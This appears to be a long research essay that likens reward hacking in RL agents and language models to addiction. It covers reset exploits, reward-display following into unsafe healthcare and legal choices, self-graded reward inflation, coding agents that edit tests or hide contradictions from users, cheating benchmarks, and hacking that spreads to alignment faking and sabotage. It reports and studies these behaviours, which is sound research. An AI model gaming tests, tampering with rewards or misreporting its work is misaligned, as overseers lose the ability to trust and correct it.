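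The agent has three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount at every step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing something new lowers the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door brings the matching need down to 0. The agent's overall drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward at each step is the fall in drive:

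r = D(now) − D(next)

In some runs, the agent could also reset all three needs to 0. Doing this at the start earned it 0.75 at once. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step and the agent does nothing to relieve them for 40 steps, each need rises to 0.25. The drive rises to 3 × 0.25² = 0.1875, so the agent loses 0.1875 over those steps. Resetting again only earns this back, so the total is still 0.75.

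The same cancellation happens whatever the agent does. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, leaving D₀ − D_T. Since D_T cannot be negative, the total cannot exceed D₀, which is 0.75. The reset does not affect the proof, because it only sets the drive to 0.

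The total reward is still at most 0.75 with discounting. The first reward contains −D₁ and the discounted second reward contains +γD₁, and these add up to −(1 − γ)D₁. This sum is never positive when γ is between 0 and 1, and the same holds for every later drive.

An agent can earn much more than this, but only by completing the task. An agent that resets its needs once and reaches the goal at step 18 earns 0.75 from the reset and about 0.97 from the task. It loses at most 0.03 as its needs grow again, so its total is about 1.69 without discounting.

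Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task, with discounting. At the growth rates used in the reset experiments, the best solution found for each layout used the reset once or twice, still completed the task, and earned at least 1.46. Metoyer ran this check after the experiments and assumed that the agent could see the whole grid, whereas the agents in the experiments saw only a small area around them.

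### What the reset did

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly but also learns values. Each run lasted two million steps. Some runs normalised advantages, dividing them by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Advantages normalised | Runs solved with reset | Runs solved without reset |
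|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, total | | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The reset also made the agents do worse than agents with no needs. With normalised advantages, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to 20 of 20, but adding the reset as well lowered it to 1 of 20. Without normalisation, agents with only the task reward never solved DoorKey, so agents with the reset could not have done worse.

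The agents with the reset picked up the key in most episodes, but opened the door in only 14–17% of them. When Metoyer replayed their policies, the agents earned a total reward of about 0.69 to 0.72 per episode, less than half of what the best solutions earned on the same layouts. Finishing the task would have earned more, so the agents' behaviour was a failure of learning rather than an optimal exploit.

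### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then charged the agent each time it used the reset in DoorKey, with needs growing by 1/160 per step and advantages normalised.

| Cost per reset | Runs solved | Share of steps spent on resets (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.1, agents in seven of the runs still used the reset at least once per episode on average, but the agents solved the task in every run. They learned more slowly than agents without the reset.

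In a simplified grid, the best policy stopped using the reset once the penalty for it exceeded about 0.011. Even with no penalty, using the reset was worth only 0.012 more than not using it, because the agent relieved its needs on the way to the goal anyway. The real agents might have needed a larger penalty to stop using the reset, since the simplified grid left out the need to explore. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

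The sharp change may occur because the higher penalty gives the agent a strong reason to stop resetting before it has learned where the goal is. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would use the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. Its penalties would total 0.91 per episode at the lower setting and 9.1 at the higher one, which is many times the reward it could get from the task.

The penalty for using the reset applied from the start of training, so the experiment tested prevention rather than treatment. It cannot show whether agents that had learned with a penalty-free reset would stop using it once a penalty was added. Redish's model predicts that a drug user responds less to price as use continues, and testing for a similar effect in agents would require adding the penalty later in training.

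### Compulsion or failure to learn

The agents with the reset behaved almost at random, which doesn't look much like addiction. Metoyer measured randomness with entropy, which is highest when an agent chooses all its actions equally often. With seven actions, the maximum is log 7, or 1.946. In the four DoorKey settings, the median entropy with the reset was between 1.84 and 1.94, roughly the entropy of choosing evenly among six or seven actions. In the matching runs without the reset, it was between 0.07 and 1.14.

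The agents also did not use the reset especially often, unlike a rat that presses a lever thousands of times an hour. An agent choosing at random would use it on 14% of steps. When needs grew by 1/160 per step, the agents used it on 6% of steps with normalisation and 10% without. When needs grew faster, they used it on 27% with normalisation and 19% without.

The agents could have reset rarely without being indifferent to the reset, because resetting again immediately gives almost no reward. They also reset more often when their needs grew faster, so they had probably learned something about when it was useful. But Metoyer prefers to describe the result as PPO failing to learn the task rather than learning to tamper.

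Most agents never developed a habit of succeeding that they could then lose. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early in training. Two of them went on to solve the task. Of the other 77, only seven showed a clear rise in success followed by a decline, and none of those seven had ever succeeded in more than about 20% of recent episodes.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. Even an agent that acts at random uses the reset often enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75. The agent is rewarded often for relief but rarely for reaching the goal, so the frequent reward may outweigh the rare one.

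The reset also removes a source of guidance. Without the reset, an agent that ignored its needs would have its drive rise from 0.75 to 3, a loss of 2.25. It can avoid much of this loss by picking up the key and opening the door, which also bring it closer to the goal. But losing this guidance cannot be the whole explanation, because agents with only the task reward never had this guidance and still solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs.

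### Agents that kept picking up the key

Some agents without the reset behaved more compulsively, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. Metoyer calls this behaviour farming. In DoorKey with normalised advantages, farming occurred in none of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 per step, in 9 of 20 at 1/40 and in 18 of 20 at 1/30.

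Farming was also a failure of learning. At a growth rate of 1/20, picking up and dropping objects made up about half or more of the farming agents' actions, and they lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode from their needs. They would have lost 2.25 if they had let all three needs reach the maximum, but a successful agent could have earned at least 0.97 on every layout, even with discounting.

These agents repeated one action at the expense of a much larger reward, so they are closer to the usual picture of addiction than the agents with the reset. But they still had no resolution to break, and their behaviour depended on the details of training. In DoorKey, farming did not occur in any agent earning reward from these needs when advantages were not normalised. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end, and every run solved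 the task.

### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before every round of experiments except the first. The results supported 14 of 23 hypotheses.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula combining need growth, discounting and reward size would predict farming | Only the comparison that changed growth alone came out as predicted |
| Agents paid once for each event would not farm | The scoring rule counted all 10 runs as farming, although replays showed agents prolonging episodes instead |
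| Farming takes hold before agents find the goal | Starting agents near the goal early in training did not help: 10 of 20 runs farmed, compared with 9 of 20 |
| Larger rewards for relief would cause more farming, unless advantages were normalised | Without normalisation, no run farmed at any reward size |
| Needs that grow back would speed up learning | Agents learned no faster than when needs did not grow back |
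| Normalisation would make more agents use the reset repeatedly | Agents in every run used it repeatedly, with or without normalisation |
| Agents would keep using the reset at a cost of 0.1 and fail the task | All 20 runs solved the task |
| Farming would persist in KeyCorridor | No run was still classed as farming at the end |
| At least 20% of runs that found the goal and then lost it would show learning followed by decline | Only 7 of 77 did |

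The last result matters most for the comparison with addiction, because Metoyer had expected more agents to learn the task and then lose it. A more direct test would train agents without the reset until they reliably solved DoorKey, and then add the reset. If the agents then gave up DoorKey even though solving it still earned more reward, that would look much more like a learned pull overriding established behaviour.

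## Language models that pursue a score instead of the task

Most of Metoyer's agents never learned to reach the goal, so the reset had no established behaviour to override. Language models are better subjects for this test because earlier training has already taught them to do what users ask and to avoid obvious harm. Researchers can then reward a model for something else and see which behaviour prevails.

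Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, did this with models that could see how much reward each choice would bring. They call the resulting behaviour "reward-channel addiction". The details and figures here are second-hand, from *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), an AI-written podcast about the paper.

### A workplace with a money display

Che and Wu built MoneyWorld, a collection of short workplace scenarios. Each scenario gives a model a role, a task and a menu of actions described in plain English. Every action has two hidden scores, one for the money it earns and one for how well it does the task. Training rewards only the money, and the actions that earn the most do the task badly.

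In the first version, the models could tell from the descriptions which actions would pay. Che and Wu trained one model with its earnings displayed, one with them hidden, and one with random numbers displayed instead. All three learned to choose high-paying actions, and the average quality of their work fell from about 8.5 to 3. The display made no measurable difference. Editing the balance during a test also did not change the choices of models with 3, 7 or 14 billion weights.

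In the second version, the program rewarded one style of action in each scenario, such as working fast or pleasing the user, and only the display showed which style. An honest action always earned a modest reward.

| Strategy | Approximate average reward |
|---|---|
| Guess which style pays | Less than 3 |
| Choose the honest action | 4 |
| Read the display and choose the matching action | 14 |

The best average reward is 14 with the display and 4 without it, so reading the display adds 10. In the first version, reading it added nothing. The podcast's conclusion that no amount of training could have taught those models to rely on the display is too strong. As Turner argues, training can also strengthen responses to things that merely accompany reward, so the experiment was still needed to show that the models ignored the display.

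In the second version, the model trained with a visible display chose the action that matched the display in 97–100% of scenarios from fields it had not trained on. When Che and Wu rewrote the display, the model's choices changed to match. When they hid it, the model chose the profitable styles only about 10% of the time and otherwise acted honestly. Models trained with a hidden or random display stayed honest throughout. In intermediate versions, the more a model's earnings depended on the display, the more often the model followed it.

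### When the display pays for unsafe choices

Che and Wu next tested whether this habit would override safe behaviour. They trained models only on money tasks with no safety content, in fields such as tutoring and sales. They then tested the models in fields such as legal intake and healthcare triage. Each test scenario offered one safe action and several unsafe shortcuts, and the display showed which kind of shortcut paid.

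Before the money training, the 14-billion-parameter model always chose the safe action. Afterwards it always chose the unsafe action when the display was visible and the safe one when it was hidden. In a healthcare scenario, for example, it originally sent a case for review, but after training it marked the case as low priority to clear the queue. Models from the Qwen, Mistral, Ministral and Llama families showed the same pattern.

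In another test, the safe action kept its normal reward, but the display gave about three times as much for one unsafe action. The models apparently kept learning during this test, because each run either tried the unsafe action and settled on it or never discovered its higher reward.

| Earlier money training | Offer displayed | Runs that became unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Yes | No | 0 of 3 |
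| No | Yes | 1 of 3 |

The evidence that displaying the offer matters is better than the evidence that earlier money training does, though both rest on very few runs. If the display made no difference, all three unsafe runs in the first two rows would still fall in the first row by chance one time in 20. If the money training made no difference, all three money-trained runs would be among the four unsafe runs in the first and third rows by chance one time in five. In a longer test, perhaps two of three runs without money training became unsafe.

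The most striking results also depend on an unusual training method. At each step, Che and Wu's program scored every action on the menu, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the action taken. If a model tried the rewarded action once in a thousand attempts, ordinary training would take about a thousand attempts to start strengthening it, while their method would strengthen it from the first update. With ordinary training, models followed the display in about 77–83% of the new non-safety scenarios, and the safety results still reached 100%.

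The effect also depended on the training settings. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights showed no effect until the researchers made its choices more random, and the 14-billion-weight model needed a lower learning rate to keep its original safe behaviour. Every scenario was a single multiple-choice decision, much simpler than the work of a coding agent that takes hundreds of steps.

### Four marks of addiction

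Che and Wu use the word "addiction," which suggests more than a strong preference for money. The table compares their results with four features of addiction in people.

| Mark | In a person | In MoneyWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Cue control | A cue sets off drug-seeking | Shown |
| Persistence | The pull outlasts drug use, sometimes by years | Partly shown |
| Escalation | The pull grows with repeated use | Not shown |
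| Conflict with an endorsed goal | The person resolves to abstain and uses anyway | Not shown |

The evidence for cue control is strong, because Che and Wu changed only the display and the models' choices changed with it. But the display also gave the models information. A model might have treated it as an instruction from its employer, especially since the prompts contained no safety rule. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the display was broken or showed someone else's earnings. A model using the display for information should ignore it, while a model with something like a compulsion might keep following it.

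Unsafe choices returned to 100% when the display reappeared, so the models' response to it had persisted while it was hidden. This looks like a relapse triggered by a cue, but a stored model's habits cannot fade with disuse. A better test of persistence would keep the display visible, stop rewarding the actions it recommended, and count the updates needed before the model ignored it.

Che and Wu found that models followed the display more when it was worth more, as an ordinary learner would, but they did not show that the same display gained a stronger pull with repeated exposure. OpenAI found that successive versions of o3 sided more with a grader against another authority as training continued, which hints at escalation. But the model could still have been learning what earned reward, as a rat does in its first trials with food.

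The models reliably chose the safe action when the display was hidden, which is one requirement for a real conflict. But nothing shows that a model still favoured the safe action while choosing the unsafe one. It may have had one rule for scenarios with a display and another for scenarios without one.

### Models that grade their own work

MoneyWorld's models could read their reward channel but not control it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) gave models direct control of that channel by letting them grade their own answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles.

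In the control condition, an external measure of accuracy determined the model's reward. In a second condition, the model also graded its answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the third condition, the model's grade was its reward.

Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.2. A model that instead gives itself a 1 gains an average of 0.8 on that answer and loses nothing later, because it can do so again next time. Africa and Ting proved that this holds however steeply the agent discounts the future, as long as the top grade is always available and honest work earns less than 1.

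When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. For film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when self-grades set the reward and near zero or negative when they did not.

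Controlling the reward therefore made the grades much more inflated, but some of the inflation in summaries came from the accuracy measure. It counted the wording a summary shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words could get a low score even if it deserved a high self-grade.

The low accuracy is also weak evidence that the models gave up good work for high grades. When grades set the reward, a better summary did not increase it, so training did not push the models to write better ones. A model can inflate its grades and still work accurately, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75.

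This is a simple form of reward tampering, but the researchers gave the models the means to do it, as Olds and Milner did with their rats. Training subtracted an average of recent rewards from each new reward, so the learning signal nearly vanished once every grade was close to 1, as it does with GRPO. Africa and Ting did not return the models to external grading, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the inflation would have persisted.

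### Gambling without reward training

A language model can also act like an addicted person because it was trained on text about addicted people. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the average return was 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of the stake and the best choice was not to play.

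When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in 0–3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rate rose to 5–72%, depending on the model. They also chased their losses, raising their bet as a share of their remaining money by an average of 58% after losing once. With fixed bets, the share rose by about 10%, but only because $10 is a larger part of $90 than of $100.

Larger bets alone did not explain the bankruptcies. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when the researchers set a stake of $70, and in 5% when it picked its own stake once, up to $70. When it could choose again each round, with the same limit, it went bankrupt in 85%. Part of this gap was because the models often declined to play when the stake was fixed. In a similar comparison, Llama bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games, and another model, Gemma, in only 21.

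In a second game, asking the models to set their own goals increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models often raised their targets during play. Telling them to maximise their reward had no such effect.

Lee and colleagues did not update the models' weights after wins or losses, so the models could not have learned to want anything from the game in the way that a person learns to want a drug by using it. The irregular prediction errors that might sensitize a human gambler therefore cannot explain the models' behaviour. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe the pattern of choices and do not attribute craving or withdrawal to the models.

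The researchers also tested whether the models would imitate an example by showing some of them a game in which a player kept raising the bet. This increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, so copying the example explains little. But the test does not rule out imitation of human text, because the models had read about gamblers during training. To test for learned wanting, researchers could reward a model for simulated wins, then check whether it gives up other goals to keep playing more often than it did before.

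*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) shows that such behaviour can depend on role-play. Ozer and Nti gave seven models workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas when they answered as themselves, but in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and frustration.

Ozer and Nti also measured impatience with a questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later. Adding a sentence about pressure multiplied the discount rate k by 2.8 in a fresh conversation, and by 12.6 when the model had already answered without pressure. A model might respond this way if it treated the sentence as a request for different answers, and the impatience does not look like a stable trait.

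### Disavowing a hack and doing it anyway

o3 told METR ten times out of ten that its plan to cheat did not follow the user's intention. METR concludes that such models understand what users want but are misaligned with it. That conclusion explains the cheating without supposing that o3 also wanted to be honest.

A language model may condemn cheating in conversation and still cheat when it writes code, because the two behaviours can come from different parts of its training. Developers may reward it for condemning cheating and also reward it for cheating on code, if their tests fail to catch it. The model would then learn both behaviours, and condemning cheating would not necessarily stop it from cheating. Actions that require giving something up would be better evidence of its goals than its statements, as they are for people who say they want to quit a drug.

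Ozer and Nti tested the gap between what models say and what they do more directly. They gave coding agents 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. For example, the specification for a palindrome checker required it to ignore punctuation and capital letters, but one test required it to reject a well-known palindrome that contained both. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code that satisfied the faulty one.

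Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, although it had never chosen a shortcut in the workplace dilemmas. Qwen3.7-Plus cheated in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. In their reasoning, these three models recognised the contradiction in 95% of cases, but they clearly reported it to the user in only 27%.

The best candidate for a conflict within a single attempt comes from *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests with planted opportunities to cheat. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities. After a checker rejected seven designs, the model searched for a colleague's submission. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model thought that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, "so I shouldn't look at or copy it", but its next action was to read the file.

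This resembles Flanagan's "performatively inconsistent" addict more closely than o3's answers do, because the resolution came immediately before the lapse. It is still one example, and a summary of reasoning may leave out whatever led to the action. The model read the start of the file, but the excerpt ends before showing whether it used what it found. Researchers could test whether the model had an endorsed goal by seeing if it would block its own access to the file in advance, when doing so would lower its score.

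### Forbidding hacks and adding pressure

Many models cheat much less after a short reminder to be honest, whereas a person who has resolved to stay sober usually gains little from being told again that drugs are forbidden. Phan and colleagues added one of two reminders to the CheatBench prompts, which otherwise only implied that models should be honest.

| Agent | No reminder | Told to do its own work | Told "Don't cheat!" |
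|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra nearly stopped cheating when told not to, which suggests that it could control the behaviour and had not treated the implicit expectation against cheating as binding. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept cheating in most tests even after being told not to. That is closer to compulsion, though it could also mean the model gives little weight to such instructions.

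Ozer and Nti obtained a larger effect by removing an ambiguity. Their original prompt told agents to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They added one sentence saying that the specification took priority if it conflicted with the tests. Cheating then fell to zero across 280 attempts by seven models, including one that had cheated every time before. Those models had apparently interpreted passing the tests as the more important instruction, so their earlier cheating is poor evidence that they could not resist cheating.

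In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted solution files and software bugs in text versions of games such as Wordle. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it in all five models tested but did not eliminate it. Most models also hacked more when the games were harder. A hack offers the most when honest work is least likely to succeed, as with the one successful hack in a group of failed repairs.

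Pressure had little effect. Roth and colleagues told some models that their existence depended on winning, but Claude and Gemini models hacked less under greater pressure. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, threats and criticism had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Stress can strengthen a person's craving, but these results show no sign of a similar effect in language models. However, the studies tested only descriptions of stress, and a model may not respond to a threat in a prompt as an animal responds to danger.

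### Hacking again after the first time

Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" because models that hacked once almost always did so again. They had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of all earlier games. The models often played several games before they found and read the hidden solution file. After that, their hacking rate was much higher than their average over all games.

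A model would show the same pattern if it had only learned where the file was, without becoming more attracted to it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding the file in each game until it finds it, then uses it in that game and every later one. Over ten games, it will hack in about 41% of them on average, but it will hack in 100% of the games after its first hack.

The models' weights also stayed the same, so any change was in the text they carried from one game to the next. Researchers could separate knowledge of the file from attraction to it by telling a second group of models where the file was before the first game. If models that had already hacked used the file more often than models that had only been told about it, the experience of hacking would have had an effect beyond that knowledge.

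### How often current models cheat

Phan and colleagues tested nine agents on CheatBench in September 2026. The benchmark covers ten equally weighted kinds of work, including mathematics, writing, coding and board games. For one of the ten, it measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards a user's views, so the overall figures don't reflect cheating alone.

| Agent | Overall CheatBench score |
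|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% |

How often an agent cheats in one kind of work is a poor guide to how often it cheats in another. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of mathematics tasks but in none of the writing tasks. GPT-6 Sol cheated in every writing task but in none of the software repairs. A single strong desire for high scores would probably produce more consistent results, so separate habits learned from different tasks and graders fit this pattern better.

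How often a model cheats also depends on the software it runs in. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of tasks on average when it ran in its developer's own software and in 97% when it ran in a general-purpose system. Older models cheated less, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues and partly because they acted on a smaller share of the clues they found.

These figures probably overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because some CheatBench checkers reject honest answers. In a task that asks agents to count jigsaw pieces, for example, the checker accepts only a planted number, not the correct count, so an agent keeps failing until it cheats or gives up. Agents that suspected a test of their honesty cheated more often than the others, in 75% of attempts compared with 62%.

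Developers also test their own models on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this earlier 2026 model had a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, which fell to 20% when the prompt discouraged hacking. For Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, the rate fell from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible computer-use tasks, discouraging hacking lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24% to 31.6%.

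### From cheating to other misconduct

Learning to hack can also change how a model behaves when hacking is not an option. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic showed that models rewarded for simple ways of gaming a task could go on to tamper with their reward. They used purpose-built training environments, so they showed that this progression was possible but did not show that it happened in normal training.

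A later Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, summarized by the company in *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025, archived by Longterm Wiki), used more realistic training. The researchers first gave a model information about ways to hack, in some cases by training it on synthetic documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to hack, and it also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including sabotage of the study's own code.

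Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is another reason to doubt that what a model says in conversation shows what it will pursue elsewhere.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone and did not develop such severe misconduct. The information MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their models beforehand may therefore have contributed to the spread from hacking to severe misconduct, though the two experiments could differ in other important ways.

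The spread of misconduct from reward hacking to sabotage is unlike most of the harm that addiction causes. Dave, the heroin user in Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's post, stole and lied to get money for the drugs he craved, whereas MacDiarmid's model could turn to sabotage without being rewarded for it. The misconduct also stopped spreading when prompts during training presented hacking as acceptable, even though the model still learned to hack. Hacking earned the same reward in both cases, so the spread must have depended on what the model learned about the behaviour expected of it, and not only on the reward.

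## Reward signals inside language models

If a language model makes unsafe choices by following a money display, it may have come to want the money, or it may only have learned which choices earn it. Its behaviour looks the same either way. Dopamine researchers faced a similar problem because dopamine rises with reward, which could reflect pleasure, prediction or motivation. They tested these explanations by adding or removing dopamine and observing what changed. Such experiments are easier on a language model because researchers can read and change any number inside it.

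As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Some researchers have looked in these activations for something that works like a reward system.

### Neurons that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the activations of one layer and estimates whether the model will answer a problem correctly. The probe learned by temporal-difference learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They call each position in the layer's list of activations a neuron, and they removed neurons from the probe's input, starting with those it weighted least. The probe did about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons, and they named those that remained "value neurons".

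The standard test reads these neurons before the model starts its answer. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a problem the model will solve above one it will fail, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. In the smallest model, question length beat the neurons on both sets. The early signal may therefore partly measure how hard the question looks. Once the model had finished its answer, the neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

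The findings transfer fairly well. Xu and colleagues found similarly small sets of neurons in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and on tasks that included coding and following instructions. A probe trained on competition mathematics scored 0.69 on school mathematics.

They also compared a Qwen model with two models that other developers had made from it by reinforcement learning. About 44% of the top 1% of value neurons were the same before and after this training, compared with 1% expected by chance. Many of these neurons therefore carried information about success before reinforcement learning began, so they are unlikely to reflect a craving that reward created. Training could still have changed how the rest of the network uses them.

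### Neurons that register surprise

To find "dopamine neurons", Xu and colleagues split the model's reasoning into paragraphs and had the model finish the problem several times from the end of each. If it succeeds in two of eight attempts from one paragraph and six of eight from the next, the estimated value rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so δ is about +0.5. A second probe learned to estimate these prediction errors from the activations, and again a small subset of neurons did about as well as the full set. One neuron in the fifth layer peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

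This evidence is weaker than the evidence for value neurons. The probe was trained and tested only on paragraphs where δ was above 0.3 or below −0.3. Even then, the correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged only 0.28 across the layers of one model. Still, when the probe from the best layer chose among four possible next paragraphs at each step, three models solved 72.3% of problems on average, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

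The name also suggests that these neurons drive learning, which nobody has shown. Steinberg's laser experiment found that δ drives learning in the brain. In GRPO, however, the learning signal comes from outside the network, so a neuron can track progress without causing the model to learn.

Researchers could copy Steinberg's experiment inside a single conversation, where models can learn from feedback without changing their weights. They would add a second cue to one that already predicts success, activate the model's "dopamine neurons" when the expected success arrives, and test whether the model later relies on the second cue. Xu and colleagues did not try this. They say their analogy concerns what the neurons compute and does not establish a biological correspondence.

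### Disabling the value neurons

Xu and colleagues next set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the result for the second layer.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
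| Factual recall (EntityQuestions) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

In the fifth layer, the same operation reduced accuracy on competition mathematics to 1.2%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect in any layer tested.

The value neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that they motivate it. Accuracy would fall whether the model lost motivation and stopped trying or kept trying with damaged reasoning. Berridge's work on rats without dopamine was more informative because the researchers could measure liking separately from seeking.

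The contrast with factual recall may have a simpler explanation. If the damage made each reasoning step 2% less reliable, it would hardly affect a one-step answer but would leave a 30-step solution intact only 55% of the time (0.98^30).

Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. They have not established whether probes trained on different attempts would pick the same neurons, or how far the chosen neurons overlap with those that have unusually large activations. When they disabled four other kinds of influential component, accuracy in competition mathematics never fell by more than 9.4 points. But some value neurons could be "keystone neurons", which *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes as neurons whose removal makes a model collapse, and which are not simply those with the largest weights.

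*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a similar claim and also suggests caution. It tested neurons that other researchers had linked to false answers. The neurons did predict false answers, and suppressing them changed accuracy, but they were only representatives of larger groups of correlated neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) checked 17 models for four parallels with neuroscience and found only one, a map of world geography, in all of them. It also found that selecting single neurons was one source of misleading results. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication of their work but do not give its results.

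### Confidence and attraction

Other researchers look for a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons. They can then add some of this pattern to the model's activations or subtract it, which they call steering.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. They compared a Qwen model's activations before and after the point in a paragraph where the player met the rule. Steering the model along the resulting "value axis" made it more confident and less likely to go back and correct itself, while steering it the other way made it doubt its work and change course.

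They then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, which raised how often the copies chose it from 27% to 88%. After this training, the value axis ranked the preferred word above the alternatives more often when the model itself had written the word, but the ranking barely changed when the word only appeared in a list of options. Steering the original model along the value axis at an option in the list did not make it choose that option more often.

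A second direction, the "boundary axis", did affect choice. Jiang and colleagues built it by comparing a paragraph written before the player's first success with one written after it. Steering an option along this axis raised the rate at which the model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%. The value axis therefore looks like confidence in what the model is already doing, while the boundary axis looks closer to attraction. But Jiang and colleagues think the boundary axis may represent how likely something is to earn approval. If so, steering could have changed the model's choice by changing its prediction of approval.

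To study reward with as few other associations as possible, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, used reinforcement learning to train models in a maze of emoji, where reaching a ruler earned a reward and reaching a card index brought a penalty. The activation patterns for reward and penalty came to point in nearly opposite directions. In tasks unrelated to the maze, steering with the penalty pattern made models gloomier, less certain and more likely to refuse harmless requests.

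The same patterns affected models that had never seen the maze, so training apparently used an existing sense of "going well" or "going badly". *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the conference version, reports that most of the effects also appeared when the models learned from examples without reward. In further runs, posted as *functional wellbeing*, the opposed patterns appeared in a larger Qwen model but not in a Llama model that had failed to master the maze.

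If the rewarded emoji had become like a drug cue, it might have attracted the models outside the maze too. Han thinks it probably did not, but did not test this rigorously.

### When a task is going badly

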